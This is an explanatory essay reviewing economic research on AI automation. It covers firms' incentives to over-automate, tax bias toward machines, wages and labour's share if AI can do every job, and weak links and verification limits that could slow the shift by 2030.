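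Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half of their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay. Automating a task that a worker does for $80 therefore saves the firm $56. The worker loses $56 of income and so spends $28 less in the sector. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $2.80 of that revenue, and its rivals lose the other $25.20.

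The firm automates every task that costs less than $53.20 to integrate, which is its saving per task minus its own share of the lost spending. To maximise their joint profit, the ten firms would have to automate only tasks that cost less than $28 to integrate. Suppose integration costs rise evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $70 for the hardest. Each firm then automates 76% of its tasks, although joint profit would be highest at 40%. In general, with a saving of *s* per task, lost spending of *ℓ*, *N* firms and an integration cost of *k* for the hardest task, each firm automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The joint optimum is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, so each firm exceeds it by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

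A firm that held back alone would still lose the spending of workers its rivals laid off, and would forgo the savings from automating. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A monopolist bears all of it, so it doesn't automate too much. The problem is clearest when integration costs nothing and automation saves less than the spending it eliminates. If there are ten firms, and automating a task saves $20 but eliminates $28 of spending, each firm bears only $2.80 of the loss from its own automation. It therefore gains $17.20 per task by automating, whatever the others do. But when all ten automate everything, each ends up $8 per task worse off than if none had.

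How bad this would be depends heavily on the assumptions, and the weakest is that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it and show that, without integration costs, the fall in demand disappears if owners spend a share *ℓ*/*s* of their profits there. With their illustrative figures, that share is one half, the same as for workers. Owners probably spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, and if *ℓ* is greater than *s*, no amount of spending by owners is enough. With integration costs, firms in the model still overshoot when owners spend half, but only because the model doesn't count the money spent on integration as anyone's income. In reality, engineers would earn it and spend some of it. The same is true of the $24 that pays for the AI.

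The model also measures the damage in money. In its basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods whether people or machines do the work, so lower spending only lowers the price. Anyone who still has an income can buy more with it, but the calculation counts only wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related gap, which is that their measure understates the gain to consumers when AI produces more than a worker.

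How much firms automate also depends heavily on how much of their pay laid-off workers recover. If workers recover all of it, firms automate the right amount, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers laid off in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. If wages can fall, firms have less to gain from automation, but the pressure to automate ends only once pay is close to the cost of AI. Better AI leads firms to over-automate even more, because each hopes to take customers from the others by producing more, and these gains cancel out when all of them do it.

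The paper also treats its single-sector model as conservative, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. This seems right about each firm's incentives, because people who make chairs spend very little of their pay on chairs, so nearly all of the lost spending falls on other firms. But a one-sector model can't show that spending would collapse across a whole economy, because it leaves out where the owners' money goes.

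The model therefore gives a good reason to think that fear of losing customers won't restrain firms, and a weaker reason to think that automation would make owners poorer. The most distinctive evidence for the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs haven't reached the necessary scale, and they present the trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis under way.

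The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, $25.20 in the example with ten firms. A tax on profits wouldn't work, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A basic income would support people but wouldn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. However, an automation tax in one country could push automation abroad.

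### Taxes on workers and machines

Existing taxes may encourage firms to replace workers with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that the American tax system favours capital over labour and so leads firms to automate more than is good for society. Sara Brown's summary for MIT's business school puts the average tax rate on labour at 25% over recent decades, and the rate on equipment, software and buildings at 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labour rate above 28.5%. One reason for the gap is "bonus depreciation", which lets a firm deduct much of a machine's cost from its taxable income immediately instead of over the machine's life.

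In a simplified example, taxes take a share of what a firm pays for labour or machines. A worker who needs $75 after tax to take a job costs the firm $100. A machine whose supplier needs $90 after tax costs the firm about $95. The firm buys the machine and saves about $5, even though the machine costs $15 more to provide than the worker's labour. Automation like this displaces people and makes the economy slightly less productive.

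Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best one in their model would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. These effects are modest because taxes change a firm's choice only when automation and labour cost about the same. A task that AI does for $30 and a worker does for $80 would go to AI under either system. The tax bias also affects rented AI less directly than machines that a firm buys. A firm can deduct a monthly AI bill in full, as it can deduct wages, so the data centre's owner gets the depreciation benefit and may pass it on through lower prices.

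According to BloombergQuint, the usual defence of low taxes on capital is that higher taxes reduce investment a lot but work only a little. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reply that investment and work respond to taxes to a similar degree. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes that capital is undertaxed and warns that heavy taxes on AI would move its development to other countries.

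Acemoglu and his co-authors use supermarket self-checkouts as an example of machines that take over tasks without making workers more productive. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that this leaves out whatever useful work the displaced cashiers do afterwards. The objection is fair if the cashiers quickly find such work, but if they spend a year unemployed, the shop's small saving probably doesn't make up for what they lose.

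### When equipping a worker is cheaper

Competition also rewards firms that use AI to make their workers more productive. Suppose a worker with a $3 AI tool finishes the $80 task in one hour instead of two. The task now costs $43, so the firm can undercut a rival that pays $80, just as it could by replacing its workers. This also makes it harder for full replacement to compete, because AI that costs $18 per try now has to succeed 42% of the time to be cheaper, up from 22.5%.

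Giving workers AI tools doesn't guarantee their jobs. If the tools halve the hours each task takes, the firm must sell at least twice as much to maintain employment. That could happen with software, if many customers have wanted programs they couldn't afford, but a household with enough chairs won't buy twice as many just because they are cheaper. Firms can also use the saved time to improve the product, which preserves more of the work if customers will pay for the improvement.

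The two strategies are also harder to tell apart when AI work needs checking. At 60% success, the firm that "replaced" its workers still pays for half an hour of a person's time on each task, while the firm that equipped its workers with AI pays for an hour. If success rises to 90%, the first firm needs only 20 minutes and its cost falls to $20. The second firm then needs a tool that saves its workers much more than an hour, or work in which their judgement is worth the extra $23.

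## What happens to wages and labour's share if AI can do every job?

Giving a worker AI tools is better than replacing her only while the work goes better with a person involved. If AGI arrived and could do all work at least as well without people, most economists who have modelled this case expect that labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Many people would guess that wages would also fall to almost nothing, because nobody would pay a person $40 an hour for something a machine does for a few cents. These economists disagree about wages, partly because they disagree about whether land, energy and other things that investment can't produce more of would run short.

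### Pay and share in a fully automated economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. The first is that AGI exists, which he takes to mean that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do the same job. The second is that compute grows without bound. AGI in this sense is a recipe and compute is the ingredient, and some recipes may be very expensive. An AI therapist might need an enormous amount of compute to make up for its lack of a human touch, in which case it could make sense to leave therapy to people. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy that machines use. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

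He divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* when output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work or its marginal value does too. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* when output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests academic economics may be too. He concludes that compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them.

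The mathematics is simplest if all work is a bottleneck. Suppose an economy makes only chairs. Each chair takes an hour of design and an hour of carpentry, and 100 workers can do either. Without AI, they make 50 chairs an hour, and each worker earns half a chair an hour. Then AI arrives that can do an hour of design with 1 unit of compute and an hour of carpentry with 3 units. A chair made entirely by AI uses 4 units, so each unit is worth a quarter of a chair. A worker saves 1 unit by doing an hour of design and 3 units by doing an hour of carpentry. Once there is enough compute for AI to do all the design and some of the carpentry, every worker does carpentry and earns three-quarters of a chair an hour.

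Restrepo's general derivation follows the same steps. If replicating an hour of some task takes *α* units of compute, an hour of human work on it is interchangeable with *α* units. We can therefore convert all human work into compute and add it to the actual compute. If doubling every input doubles output, output is proportional to this total:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Y* is output, *Q* is compute, *A* is the output from one unit of compute, and *H* is the compute needed to replicate all human work, with each person doing whichever of their tasks needs the most compute. In the chair economy, *A* is a quarter and *H* is 300. Before AGI, machines and workers multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable, but after AGI their contributions add together instead.

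The table takes the workforce's 300 units as 1 and increases the amount of compute.

| Compute, with all human work as 1 | Chairs per hour | Pay per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.75 chairs | 50% |
| 9 | 750 | 0.75 chairs | 10% |
| 99 | 7,500 | 0.75 chairs | 1% |

Employment, wages and labour's share of income are therefore separate questions. In the last row, everybody has a job and earns 50% more than before AI, yet labour's share is 1%.

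Reducing the compute AI needs doesn't lower pay in this economy either. If AI needed a tenth as much compute for both tasks, a carpenter would save 0.3 units an hour, but each unit would make ten times as many chairs, so she would still earn three-quarters of a chair. Trammell makes the same point in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* about a robot that can do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Because a kilowatt-hour can do so much, power-plant owners can sell it for a lot, and the worker's pay doesn't fall. People who conclude that wages must fall to a few cents are assuming that electricity and chips will stay cheap once they can do everything.

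How soon labour's share would fall depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers, and compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to reach the first row of the table. But an AI bookkeeper doesn't have to simulate a bookkeeper's brain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity under construction could run more agents than America has workers, which suggests that each job takes much less compute than those figures imply, at least for the kind of work agents do now.

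Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. A small group with a typical mix of skills could move to a zone without AI, go back to the old methods, and produce as much per head as people did before. If they had been earning less than that outside, total output would rise when they moved, which can't happen in a market that already allocates labour efficiently.

This guarantee covers only total pay. Suppose 50 of the chair workers can only design and the other 50 can only do carpentry, and each earns half a chair. If AI learns to design first, and compute is plentiful, only carpenters are in short supply. Each carpenter's pay rises to a whole chair, and the designers get nothing. When robots learn carpentry, compute becomes valuable again, because more of it now means more chairs. Each carpenter's pay drops to three-quarters of a chair, and each designer's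 recovers to a quarter. Total pay is the same throughout, but the designers end up with half what they had. Restrepo expects sudden gains and losses like these if firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. If compute is scarce instead, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise along the way.

Pay levels off in the chair economy because only compute grows. Restrepo extends the model to let AI do research too. Technology then improves at the growth rate of compute divided by *β*. The faster new ideas become harder to find, the higher *β* is. If compute grew by 20% a year and *β* were 2, technology would improve by 10% a year and output would grow by about 30%. By his equation, production workers' pay would also rise by 10% a year, while their share of income kept shrinking.

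### Comparative advantage

A person has a *comparative advantage* in the work they give up the least to do. The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* gives the example of an executive whose time is worth $500 an hour in negotiations. She is better off paying an assistant $60 for two hours of writing emails, even if she could write them faster and better herself.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, applies this to AI. As the blog Jabberwocking summarises his argument, AI will always be valuable enough to go to its highest-value uses, however good it gets, so other work is left for people even though AI would do it better. Smith thought it "possible — perhaps even likely" that most people would have well-paid jobs. When he republished the essay two years later, he complained that many readers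 had read this as a promise.

With 100 units of compute, the chair economy works as Smith describes. AI does all the design, people do all the carpentry, and together they make 100 chairs an hour. With 300 units, AI could design 300 chairs an hour, but people could still build only 100, so some of the compute has to go into carpentry to make more chairs. Restrepo argues that specialisation breaks down for this reason, because an economy can't keep growing if one necessary kind of work expands while another stays fixed. He adds that trade theory doesn't require complete specialisation, because when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can make both goods and set their relative price.

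People in the chair economy still have jobs and a comparative advantage in carpentry. But AI can now do carpentry too, and their pay depends on how much compute they save. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people would have useful work to do, but a weak reason to expect that it would pay well. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure, though in far smaller numbers than before the car.

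The executive and her assistant also don't compete for food, but AI might compete with people for the land and electricity needed to produce theirs. Smith accepts that his argument could fail if that happened.

### Could pay fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025) bases his argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* on this kind of competition. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, with powers that add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour, which lowers pay unless capital, land or technology keeps up.

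The formula's result depends heavily on how much capital grows and on land's power. This example uses powers of 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land, since natural resources now earn at most about 5% of income. If AI multiplied labour by ten overnight, with the same factories and roads, pay would fall by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, pay would fall by only 11%. A thousandfold increase in both would lower pay by 29%, and a millionfold increase by half. But if land's power were 0.3, the thousandfold increase would lower pay by 87%.

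Barnett thinks AI could multiply faster than railways and factories, which would push wages down soon after AGI arrives. But he also thinks AI would help build the factories and invent better technology, so wages could plausibly hold up or rise for many years. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, more and more AI workers would share the same land and energy, and wages would fall, as they did before the Industrial Revolution whenever population outgrew farmland.

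In those days hunger set a floor under wages. If pay fell below what people needed to survive, some died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AI workers don't need food, so Barnett argues that the floor becomes the cost of the energy that runs them, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Landowners might earn more by using land for computers than for wheat, and wages might no longer buy enough food to live on. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

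The long-run part of this seems right if AI keeps multiplying after technology has stopped improving. The 20-year figure is harder to support. Land earns a small share of income, so its scarcity would lower pay slowly at first, and a fall that fast would have to come mostly from a shortage of other capital. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and needs $6,000 to survive. With the exponents above, pay would fall that far only if AI multiplied labour about 300 times while capital and technology stayed the same. But that many workers, able to do any job, would presumably build more capital, such as factories.

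Restrepo concedes that his guarantee fails if land is scarce, because a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land. He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But that combined rise would help landowners more than tenants.

### When pay rises as labour's share falls

Average pay equals output per worker times labour's share. Full automation raises output per worker but lowers labour's share, so average pay could rise or fall. Trammell examines which assumptions lead to each result and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion than Barnett.

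In one of his examples, machines can produce everything without people, but a person with more machines still produces more than a person with fewer. Without his terms for technology, the formula is *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)². With one worker and one machine, output is 4 and the worker earns 2, or 50% of output. With 81 machines, output is 100 and the worker earns 10, or 10%. With 9,801 machines, output is 10,000 and the worker earns 100. Labour's share is then 1%, as in the last row of the chair table, but pay has risen fiftyfold.

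In another example, pay falls even though nothing is scarce. Owners can put capital either into robot factories that need no people or into tools for human workers. As the robot factories become more productive, owners move capital into them until the last dollar spent on tools earns as much as a dollar spent on robots. A carpenter whose employer stops buying power tools makes fewer chairs, so his pay falls. If workers and tools each receive half of what they make together, doubling the productivity of the robot factories halves wages. Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover this case because his model has no capital apart from compute. Here, workers who went back to the old methods would have to rent their tools from owners who could now earn more with robots.

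Trammell concludes that if technology improves evenly, wages reliably fall only if land or something similar holds back the whole economy and AI is a nearly perfect substitute for people. He thinks natural resources currently matter too little to undermine the usual assumption that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Barnett commented under the post that these were almost exactly the conditions he himself had given, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that capital moving away from workers' tools also mattered. They mostly agree on the economics but differ over how likely the conditions are.

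Another reply to Barnett, *What about the horses*, denies that people and AI are perfect substitutes. Engines replaced horses completely, but people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. This describes people working with present AI well. It is much less certain that a person would add anything to a team of machines that can already do every job, and pay in Trammell's first example depends on whether they would.

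Wages could also fall before AI can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's *AGI Scenarios*, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold. They then drop steeply because labour is no longer scarce relative to capital, even though some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh also calculated how low wages would settle under perfect substitution. Trammell objects that this calculation depends on an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to hold fixed, and says Korinek agreed that the choice had no particular justification.

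The idea that machines first help workers and later undercut them predates today's AI. In Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs they are best at, and wages rise as computers become more productive. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the machines are software copies of human brains. Competition among the copies pushes their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, and ordinary humans live off their investments if they have any.

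*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an IMF working paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), estimates how long the bad phase might last. In its main model, robots compete with people for every task, both need traditional capital such as buildings, and only the owners of capital save. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If it is 2.5 and wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of robots, firms use about 2.5% more robots per worker.

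With that elasticity, if robots gradually become three times as productive, pay falls at first because they compete with people for work. It takes about 20 years to return to its starting level. By then owners have put up more buildings, which need human or robot labour, and pay eventually ends up 24% higher. Output rises by 71%, so labour's share falls from 61% to 44%. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages stay below their starting level for good and labour's share goes to zero. Low-skilled workers do worst in a version where robots replace only them. Their pay falls by 26% to 56% in the long run, while skilled pay rises by 56% to 157%.

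### Can automation pay for itself?

Robots and data centres have to be funded from savings, some of which come from workers, so automation that cut wages quickly could reduce its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation would no longer depend on workers' savings. They call this point *breakaway*, when savings from the income of capital and AI labour are enough to maintain the automated economy and automate further.

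Suppose national income is $100 billion. Workers get $40 billion and save 10% of it, or $4 billion, while owners get $60 billion and save 40%, or $24 billion. If continued automation costs $26 billion a year, funding it takes some of the workers' savings. If it costs $22 billion, the owners' savings can fund it alone, with $2 billion left over.

Breakaway can become more secure even if further automation makes the economy less productive. If the next round of automation lowers total income to $98 billion and wages to $30 billion, owners receive $68 billion and save $27.2 billion. Even if the yearly cost of automation has risen to $24 billion, the surplus has grown to $3.2 billion. An economy could therefore keep funding its own automation while total income fell, without anyone intending it. But the condition concerns only whether the money is available. Edhan and Hellman take as given the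 savings rates and the pace at which automation has to advance. Actual owners might spend the money or buy government bonds if further automation earned them too little.

Labour income is a separate question from breakaway in their model, since an economy can pass breakaway while people still earn a lot. Near full automation, total labour income is roughly the product of three things: the share of tasks that still need people, a measure of how much AI helps people with those tasks, and the effect of the amounts of capital and labour in the economy. Labour income falls to zero if the first factor's rate of decline, added up over time, exceeds the combined growth rates of the other two by an amount that grows without limit. If that gap stays bounded, people keep a positive income even as their share of tasks approaches zero.

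If the share of tasks done by humans shrinks by 5% a year and the income from each remaining task grows by 3% a year, then after a century the share has fallen by 99.4%, the income from each task is 19 times as high, and total labour income is down by 89%. Near full automation, jobs disappear at about the same rate as tasks, so the few remaining jobs would pay extremely well. Looking only at the pay of people in work would therefore miss the fall in total labour income.

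Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person until AI can do all of its core tasks, so jobs would disappear late in this process. If each job has ten core tasks, and the tasks AI can't do are spread randomly across jobs, then 65% of jobs still need a person when AI can do 90% of tasks, and about 10% still do when it can do 99%. In practice, those tasks aren't spread randomly, and a firm can often combine the remaining tasks from ten jobs into one job, so employment could fall sooner.

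Total labour income can fall to zero in Edhan and Hellman's model but not in Restrepo's, because the two treat displaced workers differently. In Restrepo's model, workers can always keep doing automated tasks and earn the value of the compute they save. In Edhan and Hellman's, only AI does automated tasks, so all the workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Restrepo's assumption seems more realistic for tasks that people can do separately, such as building a chair from start to finish. It is less realistic for a step inside a factory that runs too fast for people.

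In their model, with the amounts of capital and human labour fixed, adding AI labour lowers workers' income only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 1 divided by capital's exponent in the production formula, or about 2.9 for an exponent of 0.35. Berg and colleagues find a lower threshold for wages to fall at first, about 1.4, because they assume that buildings and equipment are harder to substitute for labour. They knew of no direct estimate of the elasticity, but rough calculations from data up to 2013 gave between 2.1 and 3.3. That whole range is above 1.4, but only part of it is above 2.9, and the data describe computers that could do far less than AI can now.

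### Who would get the rest?

If labour's share is 1%, most people's income depends on what they own and what governments give them. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inequality would then grow without limit unless governments acted. In the past, they say, the rich couldn't pull away indefinitely by saving, because machines and workers were complements, but that limit disappears once robots can replace workers. The rich also save more of their income and have access to investments that others don't. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms, which most people can't invest in, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

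Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For Americans, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But poorer households own mostly houses, which contribute nothing to an automated supply chain, and 42% of Americans own no stocks at all. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a figure nearer 0.95, even before differences in saving widen the gap. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, since their main advantage is underused labour.

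Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse too, but think most people would become much richer. The three run a company that works on automating labour, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They point out that social spending in developed countries has risen for a century, to between 15% and 35% of output. They compare future humanity to the citizens of Qatar, who live well in a country where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. The comparison is a little awkward for them, because Qatar's benefits go to its citizens, and most of the world's people would not be citizens of the countries that own the robots.

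Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall close to zero. He cites the usual estimates that capital and labour are complements, with an elasticity of substitution well below one. But those estimates describe past machines, and he accepts that AI could push the elasticity above one, making capital and labour substitutes.

Albrecht's more interesting objection is that capital's share can keep rising without reaching 100%. To reach 100%, capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour, unless labour became worthless, and people will keep investing only if each new machine earns enough. For example, a robot that costs $100,000 and loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models come out, has to earn about $33,000 a year to give savers a 3% return. If at any point the next robot would earn less than that, accumulation stops,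 perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without bound, so Albrecht asks who would pay for it. If compute in the chair economy stopped growing at 9 times the value of human work, labour's share would settle at 10%. Scarce land or energy could well cause diminishing returns that stop the growth at some point. Obsolescence seems less likely to stop it. A robot loses value when a better one sells for the same price, but the next year's savings then buy a better robot, so the amount of compute can keep growing. Old chips also don't always lose their earning power quickly, as the rising rent on H100s shows.

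Albrecht also objects to the steep worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, savers will fund only machines that earn at least 10%. Machines that would have earned 7% never get built, and the people who would have worked with them earn less. Owners couldn't escape a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile.

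A tax that slowed the growth of compute would hurt wages most in the decades when machines still make workers more productive, which is the period Albrecht is most concerned about. It would hurt them less in the chair economy after full automation. Workers there earn three-quarters of a chair whether compute is worth 9 or 99 times as much as their work, so the tax would lower their pay only by slowing research.

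## What could slow the shift, and how far could it go by 2030?

The models in which labour's share falls to zero assume that AI can do every kind of necessary work. Until it can, output depends heavily on the work it can't do. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps that must be done in order. If AI makes five of the steps instantaneous, the job takes five hours and output doubles. If AI makes nine instantaneous, the job takes one hour and output is ten times as high. The remaining step then takes all the time, so further improvement in the other nine adds nothing.

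Most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. Automating the first step raises output by only 11%, while automating the ninth doubles it, from five to ten times the original level. Automating the tenth would remove the limit.

Economists call steps like the tenth *weak links*. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones, such as many services, expand. Economic growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

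Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If we treat it as a step that takes 2% of the time in a job, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. That estimate seems reasonable for better versions of the programs firms already use, but it would be far too low for software that could also do the other 98% of the job. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon AI could do that.

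### How long would the last links hold?

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on his argument to predict that AI will have modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, even if it keeps improving very fast.

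The best historical evidence for this view comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow afterwards because machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. At that rate, the machine costs half as much as the worker about 23 years after the switch. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The weak links would have limited the gains from better machines for tasks that were already automated.

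They then project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model limits growth once the last weak link is gone.

Those two projections differ widely, so the weak-link argument settles little by itself. The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

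Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists and AI companies make such different forecasts. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, illustrates this disagreement. Jones presented a scenario in which growth rises to 13% by 2040, the fastest of those he considered. Bayesian Investor, who heard him present it, replied that he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

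Past automation is weaker evidence about AI if AI gets better at many tasks at once. A combine harvester threshes grain but can't do the bookkeeping, so for most of history automation removed weak links one at a time. Mertens and colleagues found that language models have been improving across many tasks together. If that continues, AI could remove many weak links within a few years of each other, at least in work with text.

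### Physical work, and the word "never"

A nurse can have AI draft a patient's discharge instructions and order supplies for the ward, but AI can't bathe the patient. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses this example to explain why AI may change a job without eliminating it. Tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects and moving around a room, have been unusually hard to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

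If even one essential physical task stayed beyond machines forever, labour could keep a fixed share of income. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, proves this for one standard production formula:

*Y* = *C*^(1−*β*) × *P*^*β*

Here *Y* is output, *C* is cognitive work and *P* is physical work. In a competitive market, each kind of work earns a share of income equal to its exponent. Suppose *β* is 0.5, AI does all the cognitive work and only people can do the physical work. If AI multiplies cognitive work by 100, output rises tenfold. Pay for physical work also rises tenfold, so labour's share stays at 50% however much compute there is.

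In Restrepo's model, labour's share approaches zero instead, because a finite amount of compute is enough for any kind of work. Bara's result holds only if at least one essential task would take infinite compute to automate, or if the total supply of compute has a ceiling. If the task needs a very large but finite amount, and compute keeps growing, labour's share still approaches zero.

In his example, Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows by about 22% a year. AI can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, when labour's share drops to 50%, and all the physical work after 92 years, when it drops to zero. These dates depend heavily on his assumptions. Ten million is the widest gap that his rough estimates allow. With the narrowest, a factor of 100, AI could do all the physical work after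 about 35 years. With the widest gap but compute doubling every year, it would take 27 years.

People do physical tasks with a finite brain and body, so it's hard to see why any of these tasks should need infinite compute. "Never" therefore seems too strong, although a delay of several decades would still matter to everyone now working. The fixed share also depends on the production formula. If physical and cognitive work were stronger complements than this formula assumes, as in the weak-link argument, and only people could ever do the physical part, labour's share would rise towards 100%.

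### Checking, signing and reorganising

Someone also has to check whether AI's work is good. If each check takes 18 minutes, one person can check about 27 pieces in an eight-hour day, however many AI produces. Christian Catalini of MIT focuses on this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. According to MIT Sloan (2026), he describes a race between the cost of automation, which is falling steeply, and the cost of human verification, which hardly falls because people can only read and think so fast. He calls the resulting difference between what agents can do and what people can audit the "Measurability Gap".

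The need to check AI's work limits how much reliable work it can add to an economy, but may not limit how much work firms give it, because firms can skip the checks. Catalini warns that firms will be tempted to use agents that do well on visible measures, such as speed or volume, while other people bear much of the risk from hidden errors. He calls the result a "hollow economy", in which AI uses real resources to produce work of declining quality. In such an economy, AI could do most tasks without making people much richer.

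AI could also do the checking, and automated tests already do some of it for computer code. This is less promising in other areas so far. The Center for AI Safety found that its AI judge was far more lenient than human reviewers.

Laws that require a person's involvement can protect much less work than they seem to. Suppose a licensed engineer has to approve every design for a building, and each design takes her nine hours to draw and one hour to review. If AI does the drawing, she can approve ten designs in the time that one used to take. The law protects only the hour of reviewing. A rule that someone must be present throughout, like one requiring a pilot in the cockpit, protects far more.

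Even where the law doesn't require a human professional, a client may want one to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Catalini expects software companies to compete for this role by accepting liability for what their AI agents do. That would remove one commercial reason to keep a professional involved, though governments could still add legal requirements to protect jobs.

Slow reorganisation is the obstacle with the most historical precedent. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to have their full effect, because firms had to develop new products, retrain staff and rearrange how they worked. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, though it was remarkable for continuing for decades.

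Still, new firms that start with AI have nothing to reorganise, and generative AI has spread unusually fast. The history is good reason to expect a lag between what AI can do and what firms use it for, but not necessarily one as long as electricity's.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how different speeds of AI progress and adoption would affect the American economy by 2030. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper, which presents the views as the authors' own. An AI company has an obvious interest in AI seeming important, although a forecast of mass unemployment could also hurt it.

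In the model, about 62% of workers have cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest have occupations that AI doesn't directly affect, such as construction. The model calculates how much work AI does by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect by how often people use it for them. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the share at 14% and the rate of use at 10%, so AI has a part in about 1.4% of the economy's work. The first figure comes from records of how people use Claude, and the second is a judgement based on surveys of firms, so the 1.4% is a rough starting point.

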